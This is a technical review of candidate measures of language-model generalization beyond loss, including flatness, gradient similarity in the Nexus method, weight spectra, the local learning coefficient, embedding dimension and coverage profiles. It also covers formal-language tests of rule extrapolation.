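Fine-tuning is the clearest test of whether flatness predicts how well a model withstands changes to its weights. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as it trained on more text, so someone choosing by pretraining loss would have picked the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens over the one trained on 2.3 trillion. But after fine-tuning on a set of dialogues, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on science questions.

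These checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on up to 128 billion tokens, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a given size to the weights, perplexity rose by an amount that increased steadily with the length of pretraining. At first the base model improved faster than this damage grew, but later the damage grew faster, so perplexity after perturbation fell and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each checkpoint prevented the later deterioration on some tasks but not others.

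They explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also adds a direction in which noise in the weights raises the loss. For layers of width d and noise of size γ, this increase is about 2dγ²s. If the weights are going to be perturbed afterwards, a feature is therefore not worth learning when s is smaller than 2dγ².

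Longer training made models flatter in Liu and colleagues' experiments but more sensitive in Springer and colleagues' experiments. Springer and colleagues think the results differ because Liu and colleagues kept training after the loss had converged, a point that pretraining on web text rarely reaches. Before convergence, the model is still learning new features. Training time therefore can't be used as a measure of flatness, and effects found in models trained past convergence may even reverse in real ones.

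The effect did not appear in OLMo-7B trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger model may not have reached the point where the damage outweighs the improvement.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links this forgetting to the curvature of the pretraining loss along the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. Raising the peak learning rate during pretraining reduced that curvature, as did sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the model to keep its loss low at slightly perturbed weights. Curvature in this direction is more relevant than the trace, which sums curvature over all directions, but computing it requires knowing the fine-tuning task.

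### A test on fine-tuned models

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether loss and flatness together predict a fine-tuned model's quality better than loss alone. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four business tasks, either in full or with LoRA, and varied the learning rate and batch size. Another language model graded the answers. They estimated the Fisher trace from only 64 sampled gradients per model.

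Before fine-tuning, the trace's correlation with graded quality mostly reflected model size. Across nine base models, the rank correlation was −0.90, so flatter models were nearly always better. But larger models were also flatter (the trace's correlation with size was −0.95), and when O'Neill and colleagues controlled for size, the correlation with quality shrank to −0.15. Any comparison of flatness across models of different sizes can have this problem.

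With the base model, task and fine-tuning method fixed, lower loss went with higher quality, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The trace, which measures flatness, predicted quality less well in all four groups of models, and in one group flatter models did worse. Among pairs of models whose losses differed by less than 0.01 nats, the flatter model did better in 57 to 77 percent of cases, depending on the group, so flatness may carry a little information about task performance beyond what loss provides.

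The trace did better at predicting what the models retained. O'Neill and colleagues compared eight models fine-tuned with two optimizers, AdamW and the newer Muon, and tested them on IFEval, a general test of instruction following. The trace had a correlation of −0.71 with the IFEval score, against −0.36 for the loss. On every task, the Muon model was flatter and scored higher. The sample is small, and the two optimizers may differ in other ways that matter. Still, the result agrees with Springer and colleagues' findings and with the results from the toy network. Flatness seems more useful for predicting what a change to the weights will destroy than for predicting how well a model does a task it has just learned.

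### Nexus and the distance between minima

Flatness is only half of what determines the loss on a new task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, consider the weights θ that pretraining has found and the nearest weights θ* at which the loss on some downstream task has a minimum. At θ* the slope is zero, so a second-order expansion gives

task loss at θ = task loss at θ* + ½ × (distance from θ to θ*)² × curvature along the line between them

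The distance is called closeness, and the curvature is called directional sharpness. If the distance is 2 and the curvature is 0.05, the pretrained model's loss on the task is 0.1 nats above the minimum. Halving the distance reduces this excess to 0.025 nats.

Pretraining text comes from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and the loss on each source reaches its minimum at different weights. A model can reach a given average loss with weights that are a compromise between very low minima that are far apart, or with weights that are nearly optimal for every source because the minima, though less low, are close together. Chen and colleagues argue that the second kind of model should do better on a new task.

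For a simplified case they prove how much better. Suppose each source and the new task are independent draws from one distribution of tasks, and each loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature a. Let σ² be the average squared distance of the tasks' minima from their centre, and K the number of sources. Then

expected loss on the new task = expected training loss + aσ²/K

At equal training loss, the model with the smaller spread σ² generalizes better, but the advantage shrinks as the number of sources grows. With a = 1 and σ² = 1, the extra loss is 0.5 nats for two sources and 0.02 nats for fifty. Chen and colleagues say that real corpora typically have more than fifty sources, so the theorem alone would predict only a modest benefit.

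Finding every source's minimum during training would take far too much computation, so they use gradient similarity as a proxy. This is the cosine of the angle between two sources' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. When it is high, a training step that helps with one source also helps with the other. They also prove that gradient similarity bounds the distance between minima, but the bound applies where training has converged and the sources' gradients cancel. With two sources, the gradients are then exactly opposite and the cosine is −1, however far apart the minima are. Only the lengths of the gradients still reflect the distance. Cosine similarity is therefore reasonable to encourage during training, but it doesn't measure how close the minima are in a finished model.

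The Nexus method pushes the weights, on average, to where different batches' gradients are more alike. Ordinary training computes the gradients of several batches at the same weights and adds them up. Nexus makes a copy of the model and moves it a small, fixed distance along the first batch's gradient. It computes the second batch's gradient at the new position, moves the copy again, and continues through the batches. The copy's total displacement then replaces the gradient in the normal update. Because each gradient depends on the steps before it, the displacement contains an extra term that makes the gradients more similar. Nexus uses the same number of forward and backward passes as ordinary training, and its main extra requirement is memory for the copy.

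Chen and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. The table shows their results for the largest, under two learning-rate schedules. One, used in their main experiments, keeps the rate constant for most of the run before lowering it, and the other reduces it gradually along a cosine curve. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| 3-billion-parameter model | AdamW, constant | Nexus, constant | AdamW, cosine | Nexus, cosine |
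|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 | 1.526 | 1.528 |
| Loss on OOD text | 1.302 | 1.290 | 1.255 | 1.250 |
| Average loss on benchmarks | 1.633 | 1.601 | 1.572 | 1.541 |
| GSM8K (percent) | 44 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| MATH-500 (percent) | 32 | 40 | 32 | 41 |
| Average accuracy (percent) | 37.1 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 43.4 |

In the main experiment, Nexus lowered the OOD loss by 0.012 nats and raised the GSM8K score by 15 points at almost the same pretraining loss. The GSM8K gain disappeared with the cosine schedule, where AdamW alone reached 60 percent. The average benchmark loss is more consistent evidence, since it fell by about 0.03 nats under both schedules. The gain in average accuracy also grew with model size, from 0.8 points for the smallest model to 3.2 for the largest.

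It is less certain whether closeness explains these gains. To measure closeness, Chen and colleagues trained the finished models further on each benchmark until they reached a minimum. With Nexus, the distance to the GSM8K minimum was 2.7 percent shorter, but most other distances changed by less than 1 percent. Gradient similarity between the pretraining text and GSM8K, the benchmark with the largest gain, fell from 0.037 to 0.033. When they strengthened the Nexus term further, similarity kept rising while the pretraining loss got worse and average accuracy dropped to 37.7 percent, so similarity can't rank models whose losses differ.

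A simpler explanation is that Nexus changes the effective mixture of data. Each batch moves the copy by the same distance, so sources with small gradients gain influence. When Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics from 10 to 70 percent, Nexus helped less with mathematics and more with general knowledge. They themselves suggest that it acts like a dynamic data mixture. They showed that normalizing the gradient once per update brings no benefit, but that experiment doesn't test the effect of normalizing each batch separately.

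The theory assumes that sources and downstream tasks come from one distribution, so it leaves out the cases where loss is least informative. School mathematics may well resemble a typical source, because the corpus contains a good deal of mathematics, but a prompt format that almost never occurs in the corpus does not. The theorem doesn't show that bringing the minima for code and web pages closer together will bring the model closer to a minimum for that format. Outsiders also can't check how far the OOD text is from the pretraining data, because both are ByteDance's own.

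### Spectra of weight matrices

Some measures use only the weights. For each weight matrix W, the eigenvalues of WᵀW show how strongly W stretches its inputs in different directions. In a matrix of random numbers, these eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training typically produces a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest. If the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ falls off like λ^(−α), the exponent α describes how heavy the tail is, with a smaller α meaning a heavier tail.

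Yang, Theisen and colleagues argued for measures that use only the weights. They compared 28 measures on hundreds of transformers, and those based on heavy tails correlated more strongly with test performance than better-known measures did.

A layer's spectrum can indicate how thoroughly the layer has been trained but not what it has learned, which limits its use for comparing models with matched loss. For example, the last layer of a language model has one row of weights for each token. Swapping the rows for "wine" and "milk" leaves WᵀW, and therefore every eigenvalue, unchanged, but the model now predicts "milk" wherever it used to predict "wine". Multiplying a whole matrix by ten also leaves the exponent unchanged, so the exponent does not detect the kind of rescaling that matters for fine-tuning.

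### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures the volume of weights around a solution whose loss is nearly as low. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w². The weights with a loss below ε form an interval whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), so making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the interval by a factor of 10. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the width is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the same change in ε shrinks it by a factor of only 3.2. The exponent, 1/2 or 1/4, is the local learning coefficient. A lower value means that more of the surrounding weights have nearly the same loss, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

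The coefficient can distinguish between minima that have the same Hessian. For example, the second derivative of w⁴ is zero at its minimum, and so is that of a loss that doesn't depend on w, so the trace of the Hessian is the same for both. At an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves upwards in all d directions, the coefficient is d/2. It can be much lower for neural networks, because their loss is flat or nearly flat in many directions.

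To estimate it, researchers let the weights wander around the trained solution, using gradient steps with added noise, and record how much higher the loss is on average:

estimate = (n / log n) × (average loss while wandering − loss of the trained model)

Here n is the number of training examples. The estimate depends on the step size and on how tightly the sampler is held near its starting point, and both are hard to choose for a large model.

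Rescaling a network does not change its true coefficient, so the coefficient avoids the objection to flatness. But this also means the coefficient is 1/2 for both versions of the toy network. Neither it nor any other measure unaffected by rescaling can be used to predict that one version will change fifty times as much as the other in fine-tuning.

### The dimension of embeddings

The remaining candidate, intrinsic dimension, is computed from activations. A model may represent each text as an embedding, a vector of 1,000 numbers, while the embeddings it produces lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. The intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions of that surface. Researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring embeddings, without labels.

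Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, explain why the intrinsic dimension d of a model's embeddings might matter. The error from representing a distribution with n sample points shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d). With 10,000 examples, this factor is 0.1 for d = 4 but 0.63 for d = 20. They prove a bound on the generalization gap that multiplies this error by the sensitivity of the later layers, meaning how strongly those layers can amplify a small change in the embedding.

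Yu and colleagues' test on language used 12 models, from BERT-Tiny to DeBERTa-XLarge, that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A lower dimension in the last layer correlated with higher accuracy. The models differ greatly in size, and their accuracies range from 60 to 91.5 percent, so their loss would presumably have ranked them well too. Yu and colleagues had no access to the training losses and used test accuracy instead of the gap that the bound concerns.

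An experiment with a small image classifier suggests that low dimension alone is not enough for good generalization. Narrowing one layer from 100 units to 10 reduced the dimension of its embeddings, but the later layers became more sensitive and the generalization gap did not consistently improve. The dimension estimate also depends on the number of neighbours used, and larger neighbourhoods gave better correlations.

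### Inputs and costs

Apart from access to the weights or activations, these measures differ a good deal in what someone needs in order to compute them.

| Measure | Main cost | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian or Fisher trace | One backward pass per sampled token, from 64 to 500,000 in the experiments above | Text from the training distribution |
| Random perturbation | One evaluation of the loss per draw of noise | Text from the training distribution |
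| Rényi sharpness | Many products of the Hessian with a vector, for each layer | Training examples |
| Gradient similarity | One gradient per source, repeated during training | Training text sorted by source |
| Closeness to a task | Further training until the task's loss reaches a minimum | Examples of the task itself |
| Weight spectrum | One decomposition per weight matrix | None |
| Local learning coefficient | Many noisy gradient steps | Training examples |
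| Embedding dimension | One forward pass per text | Held-out text without labels |

Measuring closeness to a task takes so much data from the task that researchers could test the model on that data instead. Measures that use ordinary text are averages over that text, like the loss, so they barely reflect rare prompts unless researchers compute them on such prompts instead.

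## Coverage: whether good answers keep enough probability

An average such as the loss can hide very large errors on a few responses. The coverage profile counts those errors. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) introduced it to explain how well a pretrained model does when given many attempts at a task or after further training with reinforcement learning. The profile depends only on the probabilities the model gives to whole responses, so computing it doesn't require access to weights or activations.

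### Best-of-N sampling

In Best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same prompt and a scoring procedure keeps the best one. If a program can check the answers, the method succeeds whenever at least one of them is correct. Pass@N is the share of problems on which this happens. If each independent attempt is correct with probability q,

probability of at least one correct answer = 1 − (1 − q)^N

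If q = 0.01, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 percent with 100 attempts and 99 percent with 460. If q = 0.00001, the chance with 100 attempts is only 0.1 percent. The chance depends mainly on whether q is well above 1/N. At N = 100, raising q from 0.05 to 0.5 makes almost no difference, because 0.05 already gives a 99.4 percent chance.

The coverage profile applies the same idea to every response in the data. For each N,

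Cov_N = share of responses for which true probability / model's probability ≥ N

The prompts and responses both come from the data distribution. If Cov₁₀₀ is 0.02, the model assigns at most a hundredth of the true probability to 2 percent of responses. We call these responses under-covered at N = 100. Lower values are better, despite the name. Other papers, such as *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), use "coverage" to mean Pass@N, where higher is better.

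Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed. Suppose a source gives good answers to a task, and the fraction of its answers that are under-covered at M, Cov_M, is at most half. Then with 2M ln(1/ε) attempts, the model's success rate is at most Cov_M + ε below the source's. For example, if M = 100, ε = 0.01 and Cov₁₀₀ = 0.02, about 920 attempts bring the model to within 3 percentage points of the source.

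Conversely, every model has some task on which Best-of-N falls short of the source by at least half of Cov at 2N. The proof constructs that task by counting the under-covered responses as correct and all others as incorrect. A model with a poor coverage profile therefore falls short on some task, but that task may not matter in practice.

### The mean and the tail

The KL divergence and Cov_N both summarize the log ratio of a response's true probability to the model's probability. The KL divergence is the mean of this log ratio over responses, while Cov_N describes its upper tail by giving the share of responses for which it is at least log N.

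Two invented models show how far these can come apart:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 0.1 on every response | 10 on 1% of responses, 0 on the rest |
| KL divergence | 0.1 nats | 0.1 nats |
| Cov₁₀₀ | 0 | 1% |

The threshold at N = 100 is log 100, or about 4.6. Model A gives every response about 90 percent of its true probability, so it never comes near the threshold. Model B gives 1 percent of responses about 1/22,000 of their true probability, and a hundred attempts will hardly ever produce them. (Probabilities have to add up to 1, so A must put 9.5 percent of its probability, and B 1 percent, on responses that the data never contain.)

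A low KL divergence does limit how bad coverage can be:

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

For both models the right-hand side is 0.1/3.6, or about 2.8 percent, and their values of 0 and 1 percent are below it. The inequality holds because each under-covered response contributes a log ratio of at least log N to the average. The division by e allows for responses that the model overrates, whose negative log ratios lower the average.

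This inequality uses the KL divergence of the whole response, so its guarantee is weak for long responses. If a model's KL divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, it reaches 5 nats over 500 tokens. At N = 100, the inequality then allows every response to be under-covered, and it guarantees a Cov_N of at most 10 percent only when N exceeds 10²².

### The coverage principle

Coverage can still be good when the KL divergence is very large. Suppose a response has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61 percent chance that the response never appears, and in that case the model that fits the data best gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.1 percent, however large N is.

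The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* generalizes this example. It assumes that the training examples are independent, that training finds the model with the highest likelihood on them, and that the class of possible models contains the true distribution. Under these assumptions, Cov_N is, with high probability, at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the usual estimation error for a class of that richness, divided by log N, so it shrinks as N grows. The second accounts for responses that the training set missed. It depends on the richness of the class only at a coarse resolution, where two models count as different only if their log probabilities differ by at least a fixed fraction of log N.

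Neither term explicitly contains the length of the response, whereas the comparable general bound on KL divergence has a factor that can grow in proportion to length. In this sense coverage generalizes faster than cross-entropy. The proof works because a model that under-covers 5 percent of responses will usually lose at least log N nats, compared with the true distribution, on a similar share of the training examples. It can't gain enough on the other examples to make up for this, so it can't be the model with the highest likelihood. The argument requires only a minimum loss per failure, so it holds whether a failure loses 10 nats or 10,000, though the KL divergence would be very different.

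The result requires strong assumptions, including that the model can represent the true distribution of human text. No one knows whether any transformer can, and the result can fail if it can't. Chen and colleagues construct a case with two candidate models. The first is slightly wrong on common prompts, while the second is exactly right on those but badly wrong on a rare prompt. Maximum likelihood can pick the second, even though the first has perfect coverage.

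Developers also don't compute the model with the highest likelihood. In a simplified language model with fixed features, coverage after one pass of plain stochastic gradient descent can worsen as responses get longer. Dividing each update by roughly the size of the gradient removes this dependence on length. Chen and colleagues suspect that the Adam optimizer has a similar advantage, but they haven't proved it. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't give a number for any particular model.

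### Lower KL divergence with worse coverage

To see the two quantities diverge in training, Chen and colleagues taught small GPT-2-style transformers to find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists the connections in a layered graph, and the model has to write a path from the first layer to the last. Each graph has four valid paths, but the data contain only one, chosen by a rule about odd and even node numbers. The rule is reversed in 10 percent of the graphs. The prompt contains a clue to whether the rule is reversed, but it was too hard for the model to learn.

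During 50,000 steps of fine-tuning on this mixture, the KL divergence kept falling. Coverage improved at first and then worsened in the second half of training. An idealized calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model knows the two candidate paths but can't tell which rule applies, so it gives them the same probabilities for every graph:

| Probability of the common and the rare rule's path | KL (nats) | Cov₄ | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@12 |
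|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 93.8% | 99.98% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Moving from the first row to the second halves the KL divergence and makes the first attempt much more likely to succeed, but it lowers the chance of success within twelve attempts. The experiment showed the same pattern. KL divergence and coverage predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N, and coverage predicted it better for large N. The effect was modest, judging by Chen and colleagues' plot of Pass@12, where the axis starts at about 0.96. Every training batch contained fresh graphs, so overfitting can't explain the decline.

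A second experiment varied the length of the paths between 8, 16 and 24 middle layers. About 5 percent of the graphs were too hard to learn from the available examples, and on those the right path depended on a choice between two nodes in half of the layers. Guessing adds 0.69 nats to the KL divergence for each such choice, so the divergence increases with path length, but the share of graphs the model fails on stays the same. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, while Cov₁₆ did not depend on path length.

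Chen and colleagues designed both tasks to separate the two quantities. Their results show that this separation can occur in ordinary training, but not how large it is for models trained on web text.

### Choosing a checkpoint by tournament

Nobody can compute the coverage profile directly for human text, because the true probabilities are unknown, unlike in the graph experiments. The KL divergence has the same problem, but we can still rank models by it, because ranking them by loss gives the same order. That doesn't work for coverage, which depends on whether each response's ratio passes a threshold, so the unknown true probability doesn't cancel out. Coverage can be computed directly in distillation, where a teacher model with known probabilities supplies the data.

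Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the candidates with one another. For each model and each rival, they compute the share of held-out responses to which the rival assigns at least N times as much probability as the model does. A model's score is its highest share against any rival, and they select the model with the lowest score. The procedure requires only held-out responses and the probabilities each candidate assigns to them.

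The two idealized models from the table illustrate this with N = 4. On the 10 percent of graphs with the rare rule, the even model gives the right path five times as much probability as the skewed model (0.5 against 0.1), so the skewed model scores 10 percent. On the other graphs, the skewed model gives the right path only 1.8 times as much probability as the even model (0.9 against 0.5), so the even model scores 0 and wins. Choosing by loss would have selected the skewed model. In the actual experiment, the tournament likewise selected checkpoints with better Pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

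The tournament's guarantee doesn't require any candidate to match the true distribution, but it is loose. With N = 100, it bounds the winner's coverage at 1,000 by a constant times the best candidate's coverage at 10, plus about 0.1 and a sampling error. A second version of the tournament removes the 0.1, but it requires sampling from the models and assumes that one candidate is not far from the true distribution on any response. Neither version can detect a response that all the candidates under-cover, because no candidate gives that response a much higher probability than the others do.

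### Evidence from larger models

The tests on larger language models measure Pass@N, which is easier to observe than the coverage profile. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then trained them by reinforcement learning, with a program checking the answers. They asked which score, measured before reinforcement learning, best predicted average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks afterwards.

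They estimated Pass@64 from 256 answers to each problem. The estimate is the probability that a random selection of 64 of those answers contains at least one correct answer. For a problem with 4 correct answers, Pass@64 is 69 percent and Pass@1 is 1.6 percent, so Pass@64 gives much more credit for problems that a model solves occasionally. The table shows Spearman rank correlations between each prediction and the final accuracy.

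| Predictor | Llama3-8B, same data source | Mistral-NeMo-12B, same data source | Llama3-8B, different datasets | Mistral-NeMo-12B, different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was clearly better than Pass@1, but hardly better than held-out loss where both were available. The comparison with held-out loss is the one that matters for a new generalization measure. Pass@64 did have an advantage when the fine-tuning datasets differed, because Kang and colleagues then had no common validation text on which to compare losses. They left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the correlations because its final accuracy was nearly the same regardless of the fine-tuning.

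Held-out loss can be a poor guide to first-attempt success. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned language models to answer questions as agents and found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was a misleading choice for Pass@1. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' findings, because further fine-tuning can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@N. Suppose a model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and more training changes these rates to 70 and 0 percent. Average Pass@1 rises from 30 to 35 percent, while average Pass@10 falls from 83 to 50 percent.

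*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training on cross-entropy loss can lower Pass@N in mathematics, and attributed the drop to overconfidence. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) found the same pattern in robot control. Pass@N for large N peaked early in training and then declined, while the average success rate held steady or improved. Of two checkpoints with similar average success, the earlier one, which had the higher Pass@N, did better after further training. But when average success differed, Pass@N alone didn't reliably rank the checkpoints.

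### Can reinforcement learning do without coverage?

Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only if the model produces it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5 percent of the time before training and 99.9 percent afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5 to 10 percent, and Qwen3-8B, which never produced it in 10,000 samples, stayed at zero.

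They then argue that this limit comes from the all-or-nothing reward. On one competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at a 3.9 percent success rate. Rewarding only correct answers raised the rate to 10.2 percent, while giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2 percent. Starting probability therefore predicts the outcome poorly unless one also knows the kind of reward.

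The result is weaker evidence against the coverage principle than it may seem. A model that succeeds 3.9 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, so Best-of-64 would usually have a correct answer to choose from. When Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the correct answer, its success rate was zero and stayed there even with partial credit, although the model earned more of that credit. *The Coverage Principle* leaves open the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning.

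### What the coverage profile leaves out

The link between coverage and Best-of-N depends on a reliable way to pick the right answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that Pass@N measures only whether some sample is correct and doesn't identify which one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that when an imperfect reward model selects the answer, more samples can make the result worse, because the selected answer may score highly only through the reward model's errors.

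The data distribution must also contain good answers. If 10 percent of its responses are correct, and the model under-covers a share ε of the data at N/10, the resulting error on the task can be as large as 10ε. The coverage profile doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, so if 90 percent of the web's answers to some question repeat a mistake, a model that never makes the mistake has a very poor coverage profile on that question.

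The profile also depends on wording, because it compares the probabilities of complete texts. A model that reaches the right answers by reasoning unlike that in the data is therefore counted as covering the data poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest a variant that uses only the final answer. It is never higher than the original measure and is enough for tasks where only the answer matters.

Coverage determines only some of the behaviour that loss leaves undetermined. It is sensitive to rare responses, but it still weights prompts by how often they occur. A prompt with zero probability adds nothing to Cov_N at any N, so coverage can't predict how the models trained on strings of a's and b's continue a string in the wrong order. The copy in the earlier example, which swaps its answers on one prompt in a million, assigns the right answer about 1/99 of its true probability on those prompts. At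 N = 50, this raises the coverage profile by only about one in a million.

One could compute the profile on such prompts alone, because its definition doesn't require prompts to follow the training distribution. The tournament would then need prompts of that kind with responses worth imitating. If a program can check new answers, measuring Pass@N on the same prompts is simpler, so the tournament is most useful when there are good example responses but no automatic way to check new ones.

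## Tests in which the true rule is known

With web text, researchers can rarely say which inputs are new to a model or what the right response to an unusual input would be. When they generate artificial data from a rule they wrote, they know exactly which strings have zero probability and can check any continuation against the rule. Reizinger and colleagues recommend formal languages, sets of strings defined by exact rules, because researchers can control their structure and complexity. Small models can also learn many of these languages almost perfectly, so unfinished learning explains less of the difference between models.

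### Rule extrapolation across architectures

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) extended the aⁿbⁿ experiment from one language and one architecture to six languages and five architectures. Every string in each language obeys two rules. The test prompts break the second rule, but a model can still complete them so that the whole string obeys the first.

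To score a model, the researchers let it add its most probable token repeatedly until it produces an end marker. They check the first rule on the whole string and the second only on the part the model added. For example, suppose the language is aⁿbⁿ and the prompt is "abbb". Adding "aa" gives three a's and three b's, which satisfies the first rule. It also satisfies the second, because no a follows a b within "aa". Adding "abaa" gives four of each letter but breaks the second rule.

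A simple linear model that could not even learn aⁿbⁿ got a perfect score on the second rule because it always stopped immediately, so the first rule is more informative. The table shows the percentage of completed strings that obeyed the first rule. Chance is the score of a model that gives every token the same probability. The LSTM is an older recurrent network, and the xLSTM is a recent extension of it.

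| Language | First rule | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any string with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| aⁿbⁿ | Equal numbers | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets paired and nested | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
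| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal numbers | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Paired round and square brackets | Square brackets paired | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

No architecture was best on every language. The transformer did worst where it had to tell whether the number of a's was even, a task known to be hard for transformers. But those low scores are weak evidence about extrapolation, because the transformer also broke the rule on most ordinary prompts. Its test loss hardly reflected these failures. On the second language, the loss was 0.039, compared with 0.037 for the LSTM, which never broke the rule.

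The transformer extrapolated best on both aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, although its loss was slightly higher than that of the three other networks in the table (0.022 against 0.019 on aⁿbⁿ). Choosing the architecture with the lowest loss would therefore have ruled out the transformer.

The numbers are rough because each is an average over five random seeds, and results often differed substantially between seeds. On aⁿbⁿ, the standard deviation was 16 points for the transformer and 21 for the LSTM. Mészáros and colleagues also reported the highest accuracies they observed, which may be one reason the transformer's score is well above the 43.7 percent in the earlier experiment.

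### What counts as correct extrapolation

The experimenter's rule is never the only one that fits the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) illustrates this with the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", an operation that equals addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well, so those answers can't establish whether 125 or 5 is the right answer to 68 + 57. Testing a model on more examples doesn't remove the problem, because more than one rule fits any finite set of examples.

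Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a rational model should prefer simple explanations. They weight every possible explanation of the training data by 2^−K, where K is its algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. If K is 10 bits larger, the weight is about a thousandth as much. Quus needs an extra condition, so it gets less weight than plus. K can only be approximated and depends somewhat on the choice of programming language, so the proposal gives a reason to prefer simple explanations but no way to score models.

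They also found signs that transformers have a similar preference. During training on aⁿbⁿ, the model first learned to put a's before b's, which they consider the simpler rule, and only then learned to make the numbers of a's and b's equal. This fits a bias towards simplicity, but it doesn't show that keeping the numbers equal is the simplest way to continue a prompt that has already broken the order.

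### Compositional, systematic and symbolic generalization

Reizinger and colleagues propose three kinds of generalization that better measures should capture. One is compositional generalization, which means understanding new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that knows the words "black" and "cat" should understand "black cat".

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) measured generalization with chains of simple functions on six-letter strings, such as sorting the letters, moving each letter one place forward in the alphabet, or keeping only the vowels. They trained small transformers on some chains and tested them on others. Some models gave only the final result, while others also wrote out every intermediate string.

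Different chains often do the same thing. Sorting "cab" and then shifting its letters gives "bcd", and so does shifting first and sorting afterwards. The order matters when the string contains a z, which becomes an a. A model that has learned one order can therefore pass a test on the other without combining the functions in a new way. When Pruthi and colleagues ensured that no test chain was equivalent to a training chain, the accuracy of models that gave only final results fell almost to zero.

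They counted two chains as equivalent if their outputs agreed on at least 1 percent of random inputs. This strict criterion guards against hidden overlap between the training and test chains, but it may also make them unusually different. Accuracy also fell for both kinds of model because the test chains put some functions in positions, or next to other functions, where they had rarely appeared in training.

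The effect of equivalent chains also appears in a larger model. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3-8B to predict program outputs, a task from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Adding equivalent compositions to the fine-tuning data significantly improved the score. This resembles soft contamination, since the training data contain the tested function in another form.

Systematic generalization is combining learned rules in new ways. If Nat is Betty's granddaughter, Greg is Nat's brother and Flo is Greg's sister, a model should infer that Flo is Betty's granddaughter. The most popular benchmark for this is CLUTRR, which consists of short stories about families. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) cites results for a method that extracts such rules from a language model's written reasoning and repairs the steps that break them. On stories with 8 to 10 relations, the method was right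 62 percent of the time with a 4-billion-parameter model and 75 percent with GPT-5.4. These scores partly reflect the benchmark's own rules, which the method uses to check and complete the rules it extracts.

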